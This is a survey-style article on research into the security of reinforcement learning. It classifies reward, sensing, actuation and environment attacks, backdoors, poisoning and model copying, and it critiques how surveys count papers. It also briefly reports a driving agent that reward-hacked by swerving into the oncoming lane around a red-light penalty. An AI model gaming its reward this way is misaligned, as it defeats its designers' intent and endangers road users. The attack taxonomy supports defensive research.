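# Research on the security of reinforcement learning: how the literature grew and which attacks and defences dominated it

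## What is attacked when a reinforcement learning agent is attacked?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise the reward it collects over time. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs, robots and driving software. Research on the security of RL studies how an adversary could make an agent fail, and how the agent's builders could prevent it.

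*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) described the security of reinforcement learning as an emerging topic and reported a surge of papers over the previous five years. The field's history can therefore be divided into the period the paper described, from 2016 to 2021, and the period from 2021 to 2026, when others could address the gaps it named.

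### The loop

A self-driving car is an example of how reinforcement learning works. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving agent in a simulator built on the street map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to run it in a real vehicle. Ten times a second, the agent receives an observation of its own speed and size, the next waypoints on its route, the colour of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects. It responds with an action, made up of a steering angle (thirteen settings, up to 38 degrees either way) and an acceleration. The simulator then moves the traffic forward and returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and is penalised for hitting another vehicle (more heavily at higher speeds), crossing a red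 light, and braking or turning too hard.

The state is the true condition of the world at a given moment, including where every car is, how fast it is moving and how slippery the road is. An agent rarely observes all of it. The Tartu simulator, for example, gives each vehicle its own tyre grip but leaves this out of the observation. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) limited their driving agents' view of the road to a radius of 50 metres and did not tell them that some of the surrounding cars were permanently parked.

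The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent gets from an observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, hence the term "deep" RL. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly future rewards lose weight.

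Cornelisse and colleagues gave their agents +1 for reaching the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. *TerraTransfer* (2026), another project in which driving agents learn without human examples, used a discount factor of 0.99. We can apply these rewards and this discount factor to a car behind a slow van. If the car squeezes past, clips the van ten steps from now and reaches its goal at step 50, its return is 0.99⁵⁰ − 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.61 − 0.68 = −0.07. If it waits behind the van and reaches its goal at step 70, its return is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49, so waiting is much better.

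The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In the example, pulling out has a Q of about −0.07 and staying put has a Q of about 0.49. Q-learning, one of the standard training methods, keeps an estimate of Q and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The estimate for each state depends on the estimate for the next, so an error in one state's estimate spreads back to the states that lead to it. Other methods, including the one behind the Tartu car, adjust the policy directly, but they learn from much the same record: what the agent observed, what it did, what reward it got and what happened next.

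### Four ways in

An attacker can falsify every entry in that record, and each entry corresponds to a point on the loop.

A reward attack changes the reward signal or stored reward data that the agent learns from. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a rival who changes a driving reward from +1 to −1. If an attacker instead changes the collision penalty above from −0.75 to +0.75, the return from clipping the van rises to about 1.28. An agent that maximises return will then learn to hit vans, even though its cameras, its steering and the road are unaffected. The attack has no effect on a car that has finished training, because a fixed policy no longer uses the reward.

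A sensing attack changes what the agent observes without changing the world itself. Huang and colleagues mentioned false GPS signals, which could send a car the wrong way and into a collision, and lasers that blind its cameras one after another. They modelled the attacker's plan as a map from each true state to the probabilities that the agent will observe each possible false state.

An actuation attack changes the agent's action after the agent has chosen it but before it is carried out. For example, the policy selects "straight on" but the wheels turn right. If the agent is still learning, the attack also corrupts its training data, which now pair the action it chose with the consequences of a different one.

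Finally, an environment attack changes the world the agent acts in. The attacker alters the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which say how likely each next state is after a given action. Huang and colleagues cited work by Behzadan and Munir in which an attacker rearranged obstacles to steer an RL-driven car along a different path. The attacker can also add another car whose driver is trained to make the victim crash.

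Sensing attacks and environment attacks are easy to confuse. If a car brakes for a vehicle that exists only in its camera feed, the attack is on sensing, but if an attacker has parked a real vehicle in the lane, the attack is on the environment. The difference matters for defence because a second sensor may expose a false vehicle but will only confirm that a real one is there.

Authors do not agree on these labels. Lei and colleagues use "environmental attack" for a falsely inserted car that misleads the agent's perception. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the manipulation of rewards under "environment poisoning". *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets, adding the policy itself to the four above. Some attacks are also borderline, such as a printed sticker that stops a robot from grasping objects. *Security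 of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) classes the sticker as a change to the environment. This seems right, since the attacker never touches the camera, but a reader who cares mainly about fooled vision systems would class it as an attack on sensing. Any count of papers by type of attack depends on these choices.

Besides falsifying a signal, an attacker can delay or block it, which security engineers call jamming or denial of service.

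### Timing, knowledge and aims

A full description of an attack includes more than where the attacker enters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, classified attacks on machine learning in general by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Demontis and colleagues applied much the same scheme to RL.

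A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts what the agent learns. A test-time attack targets an agent whose training is finished. Despite the name, test time usually includes ordinary use on the road. Huang and colleagues separated testing from use. The distinction matters because an attack during a test drive can make a bad policy score well, while an attack during use can directly cause a crash. Manufacturers may also update a policy periodically with further training after the car is sold, and each update gives a poisoner another opportunity.

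A white-box attacker knows the internal workings of the victim's system, including the weights of its neural network. A black-box attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs, for instance by watching how the car drives. Many "grey-box" cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the observations and rewards but not the learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues considered full white-box knowledge unrealistic in practice but useful to researchers, because it shows the worst that could happen. Attackers with less knowledge can train a substitute model that behaves like the victim, design the attack against it, and then use the attack on the real system in the hope that it transfers. Many papers also cap the size of each alteration an attacker may make, so that the attack is harder to detect.

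As for what attackers want, the aims in Demontis and colleagues' survey look like this when applied to the car:

| Aim | Stage | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the return | Test time | The car veers into a guardrail |
| Reach a chosen state | Test time | The car drives to a dead end of the attacker's choosing |
| Teach a chosen policy | Training time | The car learns to keep left in a country that drives on the right |
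| Spoil the learning | Training time | The car never learns to drive properly |
| Plant a backdoor | Training time | The car drives well until a particular trigger appears |
| Copy the model | Test time | A competitor watches the car and trains an imitation |

These aims call for different measures of success. A drop in return is a natural measure for an attacker who wants a crash, but it can miss an attacker who wants the car in a particular street, because the car may collect plenty of reward on the way there. A backdoor (planted behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger is present) is designed to leave the ordinary return almost unchanged. Copying the model doesn't disturb the victim at all, because the attacker only observes. Demontis and colleagues classify copying as a breach of privacy, whereas the other aims damage either the agent's decisions or its ability to learn.

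### What counts as research on RL security

A search for papers on "reinforcement learning" and "security" returns two separate literatures. One is about protecting RL agents, and the other is about using RL to defend or attack computer networks. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of deep RL in cybersecurity. Its search produced 1,603 papers after duplicates were removed. Filters for academic standing cut these to 363, and filters for topic, language and length left 66. The topic filter excluded research on the security of RL systems. Of the 66 papers, 15 were about creating adversarial samples, for example malware that an RL agent has edited until a detector lets it through. A paper on such malware may well have "adversarial", "attack" and "reinforcement learning" in its abstract, but the target is an ordinary malware detector.

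Reviews often mix the use of RL for security with the security of RL itself. Huang and colleagues gave most of their article to RL as a means of defending networks and one main section to attacks on RL. Lei and colleagues complained that several of the earlier surveys they found were really about applications. The two subjects overlap when an RL agent that defends a network is itself attacked, for example by an intruder who falsifies the rewards from which it learns. Huang and colleagues said they covered both subjects because a defence built on RL can also be a target.

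Security is harder to separate from robustness. Security assumes an adversary who picks the time, place and form of the disturbance, whereas robustness, for the purpose of counting papers, is the ability to cope with noise and chance. When training the Tartu car, Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors, drawn at random for each vehicle from the range 0.9 to 1.1. They did this to prepare the policy for a different simulator, where steering responds less directly. Without the random factors, the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The factors act at the same point in the control loop as an actuation attack would, but they took no account of what the car was doing, while an attacker limited to the same ten per cent would wait for a sharp bend.

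The same project also produced a failure that involved neither an attacker nor noise. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that in about 16% of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The penalty applied only to crossing the line, which covered only one lane. Researchers call this reward hacking. The result resembles that of a reward attack, but the cause was how the designers had written the reward. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures that arise outside adversarial use, such as this one.

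The word "robustness" is not enough to classify a paper. Vassilev and colleagues noted that it often means the ability to withstand attacks, and Wu and colleagues treated security and robustness together throughout their survey. Some authors design attacks with no real attacker in mind, because training against them makes an agent more robust. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how strong these training attacks should be. Attacks that are too strong make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing, while attacks that are too weak give it little protection. Only a broad count would include such papers.

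In 2021, Huang and colleagues cited fourteen papers as evidence of a surge in research on the security of reinforcement learning. One of them, by Wang and co-authors, studied rewards corrupted by accident, and Huang and colleagues noted a few lines later that its perspective was robustness, not security.

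## How fast did the number of papers grow?

Huang and colleagues reported the surge in one sentence, followed by the fourteen citations, and gave no yearly figures. They placed it in the previous five years in their section on attacks, but in the previous two years in their conclusion. The subject barely existed five years before 2021, so a five-year surge would be growth from almost nothing, while a two-year surge would mean that a small existing literature had grown suddenly. The citations fit the shorter period better. Huang and colleagues discussed eight of the fourteen papers individually, and none of the eight appeared at a conference or in a journal before 2019.

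There appears to be no bibliometric study of RL security, meaning one that counts and maps the field's publications. The nearest ones cover attacks on machine learning as a whole. Long, Gao and colleagues (2023), for example, took 5,923 articles on adversarial attacks from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and mapped the citations between them. The growth of the RL security literature has to be inferred from surveys and reading lists, whose authors chose papers to explain and did not need to count them all.

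### Successive surveys

In *The Faults in Our π∗s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) traced research on attacks against deep RL to two reports from early 2017, one of them their own. They found that few papers had followed and called the work "sparse and sporadic". Their table of attacks contains nine papers.

The next survey with a stated size is much larger. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) set out to categorise all the literature on attacks and defences, which they put at more than 50 papers. They raised the figure to 86 in a later revision, retitled *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

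| Date | Survey | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Behzadan and Munir | 9, attacks only |
| 2021 | Huang and colleagues | 14, cited as evidence of the surge |
| 2022 | Demontis and colleagues, first version | More than 50, attacks and defences |
| 2025 or later | Demontis and colleagues, revised version | 86, attacks and defences |

These figures can't be read as a growth curve, because the first leaves out defences, the second is a list of examples, and the last is a running total that would rise even if researchers published fewer papers every year. The surveys also miss papers. The revised survey's tables include only six of the nine papers Behzadan and Munir counted, and list one of those six as a defence. The three missing papers include Behzadan and Munir's own paper on steering a car by rearranging obstacles, which Huang and colleagues used as their example of an environment attack.

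Surveys also continued to appear. The table lists three, and the bibliography of Demontis and colleagues includes five more, by Chen and co-authors (2019), Ilahi and co-authors (2021), Lei and colleagues (2023), Mo and co-authors (2024) and Standen and co-authors (2025). The last covers only systems of several agents, so by 2025 that branch of the subject had enough papers for its own survey.

Yet in 2025 Wu and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, there was no comprehensive review of attacks on deep RL and the training methods that counter them. They may have meant "comprehensive" strictly, but it seems more likely that they had missed the earlier surveys. Ilahi and co-authors had called theirs *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes much the same subject.

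The literature is scattered across many fields. The papers in the revised survey by Demontis and colleagues appeared at conferences on machine learning, computer security, robotics, control engineering, signal processing and automated chip design, and in journals on transport and vehicle technology. A control engineer and a security researcher could each follow their own field closely and see few of the same papers.

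Survey authors also have reason to describe a subject as both growing and neglected, because both help justify a new survey. Their descriptions therefore cannot replace a count of papers. Huang and colleagues reported a surge within what they called a "relatively small literature". Four years later, Wu and colleagues still described research on the security of RL as comparatively limited.

### A count by year

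The revised survey by Demontis and colleagues lists attacks in one table and defences in another, which allows a rough count of papers by year. The count below includes every paper in either table, dated by the survey's bibliography. A paper in both tables counts once in the total. The last column gives the dates of the eleven papers in Korkmaz's *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a public reading list on attacks, defences and the interpretation of deep RL policies that was last updated in June 2024.

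| Year | Attack papers | Defence papers | Different papers in all | Korkmaz's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 2018 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| 2021 | 12 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | 9 | – |
| Total | 46 | 35 | 77 | 11 |

The total is 77 papers, while Demontis and colleagues report 86. Four papers appear in both tables, and one defence appears under two reference numbers.

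The count supports Huang and colleagues' claim, at least in its two-year form. The tables contain 20 papers from 2017 to 2019, or just under seven a year, and 29 from 2020 and 2021, or between fourteen and fifteen a year, so the yearly rate roughly doubled. Huang and colleagues had thin evidence for this rise, citing only fourteen papers. The tables contain 49 by the end of 2021, more than three times as many.

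The number of papers did not rise steadily, and it fell by more than half from 2017 to 2018. The counts are so small that a few papers could make a large difference, so the drop may be due to chance.

The subject could start abruptly in 2017 because security researchers had already spent years attacking neural networks and other programs that classify images or email. Behzadan and Munir reasoned that a policy trained by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate action values, had essentially the same structure as an image classifier and should share its weaknesses. They tried two existing classifier attacks on such policies, and both worked.

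Demontis and colleagues traced how long each kind of attack took to spread from classifiers to RL. Researchers published attacks that mislead a trained classifier in 2004 and 2005, and the RL equivalent in 2017. Poisoning that stops a system from learning properly took from 2012 to 2017. Later transfers were mostly quicker. Poisoning that affects only chosen situations took one year, from 2017 to 2018. Backdoors took three, from 2017 to 2020, and copying a model by observing it took five, from 2016 to 2021. So when the literature was growing fastest, researchers were still bringing new kinds of attack to RL as well as refining the old ones.

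### Did the growth stop after 2021?

The table appears to show a rise in the number of papers followed by a fall. The yearly average dropped from about ten papers between 2017 and 2021 to seven between 2022 and 2025. Attack papers account for almost all of the fall, with 33 in the first five years and 13 in the next four. Defence papers stayed at about four a year, with 20 in the first period and 15 in the second.

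Most of this slump probably comes from the way Demontis and colleagues revised their survey. The number of papers in a survey depends on how many exist and on what fraction the authors include:

nₜ = cₜ × Nₜ

Here nₜ is the number of papers from year t in the survey, Nₜ is the number that researchers published that year, and cₜ is the survey's coverage, the fraction of those published papers that it includes. A fall in n can come from a fall in N or in c. If the number of published papers doubles from one year to a later one but coverage falls from a half to a quarter, the survey's count stays flat.

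The survey's coverage seems to have fallen after its first version, which was meant to include everything. The revised tables contain 55 papers dated 2022 or earlier, which agrees with the "more than 50" in the first version. The later additions seem to have a narrower focus. A separate table in the revised survey, which lists attacks tested on driving and traffic systems, includes six of the 33 attack papers from before 2022 but seven of the 13 since. This jump from under a fifth to more than half looks like a change in the search criteria, though researchers in general may also have become more interested in driving.

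A comparison with Wu and colleagues, who set out to cover representative work from 2021 to 2025, suggests the same. At least six of the attacks they describe are missing from the tables of Demontis and colleagues. They include Yamabe and co-authors' method for controlling an agent without access to its policy, Chen and co-authors' backdoor for teams of cooperating agents, and Bector and co-authors' method for poisoning a group of learning agents at once. None of these is an obscure variation on an attack already in the tables.

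Korkmaz's list allows a rough check. The tables of Demontis and colleagues include six of its seven papers from 2021 or earlier, but only one of its four from 2022 or later. If those proportions held for the literature as a whole, the 49 papers from the first period would represent about 57, and the 28 from the second about 112. The yearly average would then rise from 11 in the first period to 28 in the second, instead of falling.

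The figure of 112 is unreliable because it depends on four papers from a list that includes several of Korkmaz's own. At least one of the four is mainly about understanding how policies make decisions, so Demontis and colleagues may have left it out on purpose. Still, the exercise shows that a plausible change in coverage is enough to reverse the trend.

None of the 77 papers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that tunes a language model on people's preferences between answers. The table therefore does not show any growth in research on attacks against RLHF, and no correction of this kind would reveal it.

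The evidence supports a clear rise in the number of papers up to 2021, but the trend after that is uncertain. The tables contain nine papers from 2025, more than from any other year since 2021, and that may be an undercount because some of the year's work had not yet appeared. The tables contain no papers from 2026.

### Why other counts go wrong

A yearly count of database results for "reinforcement learning" together with "attack" or "security" would also include papers that use RL as a tool for security. McFadden and colleagues kept 66 of 1,603 papers, but that proportion does not measure how much irrelevant material a search brings in, because their filter for academic standing removed 1,240 papers before they checked the topic of the rest.

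Filtering papers by venue and citations also distorts the trend. This filter kept only papers that appeared in a highly ranked conference or journal, or that came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year. Citations take time to accumulate, so a new paper in a lower-ranked journal is likely to be excluded even if it would qualify three years later. A count that uses this filter will therefore tend to show a decline in the most recent years of any field.

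Dates are another source of error, because computer scientists often post a paper online, present it at a conference a year later and publish a journal version after that. The paper that introduced adversarial policies, in which an opponent learns to make a victim fail, appears as a 2019 paper in Demontis and colleagues' bibliography and as a 2020 paper in Korkmaz's. Banihashem and co-authors' defence against reward poisoning was among the fourteen papers that Huang and colleagues cited in 2021, but Demontis and colleagues date it to 2023, when a journal published it. These differences matter because the counts are small. Moving that one paper back to 2021 would cut the total for 2023 from six to five.

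The total also depends on whether one counts papers or attacks. The attack table in the revised survey has 54 rows for its 46 papers, because some papers contain more than one attack or test an attack under more than one assumption about what the attacker knows. One paper by Xiao and co-authors takes up three rows. Reading lists can also lead to double counting. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Papers*, Chen (2022) warned that some papers appear under several headings.

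Finally, the count depends on whether it includes research on robustness. Chen's list includes a 2018 paper on agents with extremely noisy observations, where the noise need not come from an attacker. Demontis and colleagues include a 2017 method by Rajeswaran and co-authors that trains a policy on many slightly different simulators, although its inventors had tested it only against random disturbances. Demontis and colleagues also include the paper on accidentally corrupted rewards that Huang and colleagues had described as a study of robustness. A strict count of security papers would drop these last two, slightly lowering the totals for 2017 and 2020.

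### Growth relative to the rest of reinforcement learning

RL as a whole also attracted more researchers over these years, so a rise in the number of security papers does not show that security received more of the field's attention. For that one needs the share of RL papers that are about security:

Sₜ = Nₜ / Rₜ

Here Nₜ is again the number of papers on RL security in year t, and Rₜ is the number of papers on RL of every kind. If the number of security papers doubled over some period while the number of all RL papers tripled, the security share Nₜ/Rₜ would fall to two thirds of its earlier value, even though a survey could truthfully report rapid growth in security papers.

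The surveys and lists described here don't provide enough data to calculate this share. They give only a sample of N, with coverage that changes from year to year, and no figure for R. A database search could supply a figure for R, but it would include thousands of papers that merely use RL as a tool, while experts picked the papers in the surveys by hand. A meaningful ratio would require counting N and R by the same rules.

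### The wider field of adversarial machine learning

Better figures exist for adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend learning systems of every kind. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted English-language articles on the subject by country from 2019 to 2024. It counts an article for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article |
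|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | +105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | +395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | +23% | 35.0 |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 30.6 |

China's 8,984 articles make up 27% of the world total, which implies a total of about 33,000. Output doubled in China and rose almost fivefold in India, while the United States and Germany produced less at the end of the period than at the start. American articles still received the most citations of the five countries, so the number of articles is a poor guide to influence. The restriction to English presumably leaves out some Chinese work.

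These figures cover all of adversarial machine learning, and there is no reason to assume that RL security grew in the same way. Demontis and colleagues list 55 RL security papers from the same six years in their tables, about one for every 600 articles in the wider field. The true proportion must be higher, because they picked their papers by hand and missed many. But even if they found only a tenth of the literature, RL security would make up less than 2% of adversarial machine learning.

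Estimates of the wider field's size also vary by source. Long and colleagues worked with 5,923 articles. A list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, which covers only adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. The Observatory's figures imply more than twice as many articles as Carlini's list, over a shorter period, because they cover a broader subject.

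According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group there has since trained a classifier on the 13,697 entries in Carlini's list and now uses it every week to pick out new papers of the same kind. The group also keeps a list of papers on the security of cars, drones, robots and other machines that AI controls. It sorts them by type of machine, so papers on RL-driven cars appear alongside papers on cars that use other forms of AI. A classifier trained on papers from the existing RL surveys could supply the missing yearly count for RL. The training papers would first have to include the ones on language models that those surveys left out, or the classifier would leave them out too.

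## Which attacks received the most papers, and why do surveys disagree?

Surveys of RL security disagree about which attacks researchers have studied most. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that most papers dealt with rewards and a few with the environment, while "almost no works" had studied attacks on sensing or actuation. In the attack table of the revised survey by Demontis and colleagues, however, the most common attacks change an agent's observations or states at test time. They fill about 23 of the 54 rows, while about 13 rows describe attacks that change the environment, 10 describe attacks that change rewards and 7 describe attacks that change actions.

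Both surveys rank actuation at or near the bottom. They disagree mainly about sensing, which is almost absent from one and ranks first in the other.

### Counting the attacks

In the first version of their survey, from 2022, Demontis and colleagues recorded what each attacker changes and whether the attack happens during training. Their tables have 42 rows from 35 papers:

| What the attacker changes | Training-time rows | Test-time rows | All rows | Papers |
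|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation or state | 4 | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Environment | 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Reward | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Action | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Nothing (the attacker only watches) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total without double counting | 18 | 24 | 42 | 35 |

An attack that changes two things counts toward two lines, so the lines add up to more than the totals. For instance, the backdoor by Kiourti and co-authors alters both observations and rewards.

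Counting rows also exaggerates some of the differences, because several of the papers on observations have two rows, while none of the reward papers has more than one. Observations lead rewards by 18 to 9 when rows are counted, and still lead by 15 to 9 when papers are counted.

The tables in the revised version of Demontis and colleagues' survey have twelve more rows than those in the first. Test-time attacks on observations or states rose from 14 rows to about 23, while reward attacks gained one row and attacks on actions gained none. Demontis and colleagues seem to have favoured attacks tested on driving when they revised the survey, and cars depend heavily on cameras and other sensors, so the wider gap between observation attacks and the others may partly reflect their choice of papers. The tables also leave out RLHF, where attackers can corrupt the reward by falsifying human preferences,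 so they probably understate recent work on reward attacks.

### Training-time and test-time attacks

Much of the disagreement disappears once the attacks are separated by stage. All nine rows that list rewards as a target are for training-time attacks. Rewards are the most common target at that stage, where they appear in half of the 18 rows. Huang and colleagues also list half of their papers, seven of fourteen, under rewards.

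The share of training-time attacks in the tables that involve rewards may even be slightly too low. Demontis and colleagues classify the 2019 paper on adversarial policies by Gleave and co-authors as a training-time attack, but the attacker in that paper trains only the opponent, and the victim's policy stays fixed. Without that paper, rewards appear in nine of 17 training-time rows.

Papers on corrupting an agent's learning mostly cover reward attacks, while papers on fooling a trained agent mostly cover sensing attacks. Huang and colleagues focused more on corrupting learning. In each of the three attack models they set out in full, the attacker aims to make the agent learn a harmful policy. But they also discussed sensing attacks on agents already in use, so their subject included the test-time papers.

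### What the 2021 review left out

Twelve papers in the 2022 tables describe test-time changes to observations or states, and all twelve date from 2021 or earlier. Huang and colleagues cite only one of them, but they cite five of the nine papers that describe changes to rewards.

Huang and colleagues leave out some of the field's earliest papers. They cite none of the 2017 attacks on observations, such as those by Kos and Song, Lin and co-authors, and Sandy Huang (a different Huang) and co-authors. They also leave out the 2018 survey by Behzadan and Munir, which had already collected these papers. Six of the nine attack papers in that survey's table concern observations, and only one concerns rewards.

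Huang and colleagues cite only one observation paper, by Sun and co-authors (2021). They include it among the fourteen papers they give as evidence of the surge, but do not mention it in their section on sensing.

Seven of the twelve observation papers and six of the nine reward papers appeared in 2020 or 2021, so a preference for recent work would not explain these omissions.

Another possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues meant something narrower by attacks on sensing. Their section starts from control engineering, where an attacker may jam a channel, delay a signal or send false readings. They wrote that attack models for jamming and spoofing the sensors of RL agents remained open for future study. The 2017 papers came from a different tradition, in which the attacker slightly alters the pixels of a video-game screen, and a control engineer might not call that spoofing.

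Their formal definition is broader, however, because it covers any false state that the attacker makes the agent observe. An altered game screen fits this definition, unless the false state must be a screen that the game could really produce. The control-engineering background may explain why Huang and colleagues did not look for the pixel attacks, but they had little reason to exclude those attacks under their own definition.

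Their wording also gets stronger as the article goes on. In the introduction, they list jamming and attacks on actuators as missing from the literature, but not sensing attacks in general. In the section on sensing, they write that very few works consider missing or inaccurate observations from a security perspective, and in the conclusion they write that almost none study attacks on sensing. The introduction agrees best with the later tables.

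Even among the seven reward papers, only five study attacks. Of the other two, one studies accidental corruption and one proposes a defence. Huang and Zhu, two of the review's three authors, wrote two of the five attack papers.

### How surveys divide the same attacks

Surveys also reach different totals because they use different categories. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Xiao and co-authors, includes an early taxonomy. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey by Lei and colleagues, organises attacks by the parts of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's states, actions, transitions and rewards.

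| Work | Categories of attack |
|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir (2018) | Observation; state; reward |
| Xiao and co-authors (2019) | Observation; action; environment dynamics |
| Huang and colleagues (2021) | Reward; sensing; actuator |
| Demontis and colleagues (2022) | Reward; action; state; observation; environment |
| Lei and colleagues (2023) | State and action together; environment; reward |

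Xiao and co-authors have no category for rewards, so a count based on their scheme could never put reward attacks first. Lei and colleagues combine states with actions, which puts both of the supposed gaps under one heading and makes their scheme unsuitable for testing the 2021 claim. Huang and colleagues discuss environment attacks in their section on sensing but say that the two are different.

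Behzadan and Munir describe possible attacks on the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the actuator and the experience memory, which is the stored record that some agents learn from. Their table of published attacks has no column for the actuator or the experience memory. A survey can therefore describe more kinds of attack than have been published.

The hardest boundary to draw is between observation and environment. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduces a new attack, notes that the two are difficult to tell apart because an observation can contain both the state and the surroundings. The problem is worse in video games, on which researchers tested many of the early attacks, because the game passes the screen image straight to the agent and researchers often call that image the state. If an attacker changes some pixels on the way, one reader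 may call this an attack on the observation and another an attack on the state or environment.

The number of papers in a category is also a poor guide to how dangerous the attacks are. In their 2019 taxonomy, Xiao and co-authors considered changes to the environment's dynamics a more realistic risk than changes to observations or actions, because they may be more practical for an attacker to make. Most of the attacks published by then were on observations.

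### How coding choices move the totals

Even with fixed categories, the counts depend on judgements about where each paper belongs. Demontis and colleagues list a 2021 attack by Rakhsha and co-authors among those that change actions, but describe it in their text as changing rewards. The attack paper's title, *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, fits the description in the text. Moving the paper to the reward category raises the revised reward count from 10 to 11 and lowers the action count from 7 to 6.

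An earlier paper by Rakhsha and colleagues, from 2020, is harder to classify. Demontis and colleagues record it as changing rewards, actions and states, but their text mentions only rewards. Huang and colleagues describe it as an attack on the transition probabilities, which makes it an environment attack. Its title, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, again supports Huang and colleagues' description.

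Surveys disagree about whether the attacks in three 2017 papers change the environment or the agent's observations. The papers are by Sandy Huang and co-authors, Lin and co-authors, and Behzadan and Munir. Demontis and colleagues list all three attacks as changes to the environment, while Behzadan and Munir list them, including their own, as changes to observations. Behzadan and Munir explain that their attacker can manipulate only the state as the agent observes it, which makes theirs a sensing attack.

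If these five papers are moved, the 2022 tables look like this:

| What the attacker changes | Rows as published | Rows after moving five papers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation or state | 18 | 20 |
| Environment | 11 | 9 |
| Reward | 9 | 9 |
| Action | 7 | 5 |

Attacks on observations still have the most papers, now by a wider margin. Attacks on rewards and attacks on the environment now tie for second place, but one environment paper is a likely candidate for reclassification. In it, Tekgul and co-authors compute a single disturbance in advance and apply it in many different states. Demontis and colleagues call this a change to the environment, but it closely resembles the other pixel attacks. Counting it as an attack on observations would put rewards alone in second place.

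The recount also supports what Huang and colleagues said about actuation. The five remaining action rows come from only three papers, one by Xiao and co-authors, one by Lee and co-authors, and one by Liu and Lai.

Other entries differ even within the same survey. The main table of the 2022 version lists Wang and co-authors' backdoor for traffic control as changing the reward, but the table of attacks on driving lists it as changing the cars' positions and speeds. An attack by Sun and co-authors (2020) is listed in the main table as changing observations, but described in the text as altering how the environment responds to the agent. These entries may describe different parts of the same attack, which a count based on a single column will miss.

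Defences have the same problem. Demontis and colleagues list a 2020 defence by Zhang and co-authors under the environment, although they describe it as a training penalty that makes the agent robust to changes in the state, and the defence paper's title refers to "state observations". The error doesn't change the attack totals, but it would make defences against sensing attacks look slightly rarer than they are.

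Behzadan and Munir's table also classifies one attack oddly. Clark and co-authors misled a robot's collision-avoidance system with artificial ultrasonic pings, which would ordinarily be called a sensing attack. Behzadan and Munir call it "sensory manipulation" in the text, but their table lists it under attacks on the state.

None of these changes would give attacks on rewards more papers than attacks on observations. Errors in classifying papers can change which attack ranks second, but the surveys disagree about which ranks first because Huang and colleagues left out some papers and emphasized training.

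### Attacks borrowed from research on classifiers

The order in which attacks on RL appeared owes much to earlier research on classifiers. Demontis and colleagues match five kinds of attack on RL to their forerunners:

| Aim of the attack | First on classifiers | First on RL | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead a trained system | Dalvi and co-authors, 2004; Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Lin and co-authors, 2017; Mandlekar and co-authors, 2017 | 12–13 years |
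| Stop a system from learning properly | Biggio and co-authors, 2012 | Behzadan and Munir, 2017 | 5 years |
| Corrupt learning for chosen cases only | Koh and Liang, 2017 | Ma and co-authors, 2018 | 1 year |
| Plant a backdoor | Gu and co-authors, 2017 | Kiourti and co-authors, 2020 | 3 years |
| Copy a model | Tramèr and co-authors, 2016 | Chen and co-authors, 2021 | 5 years |

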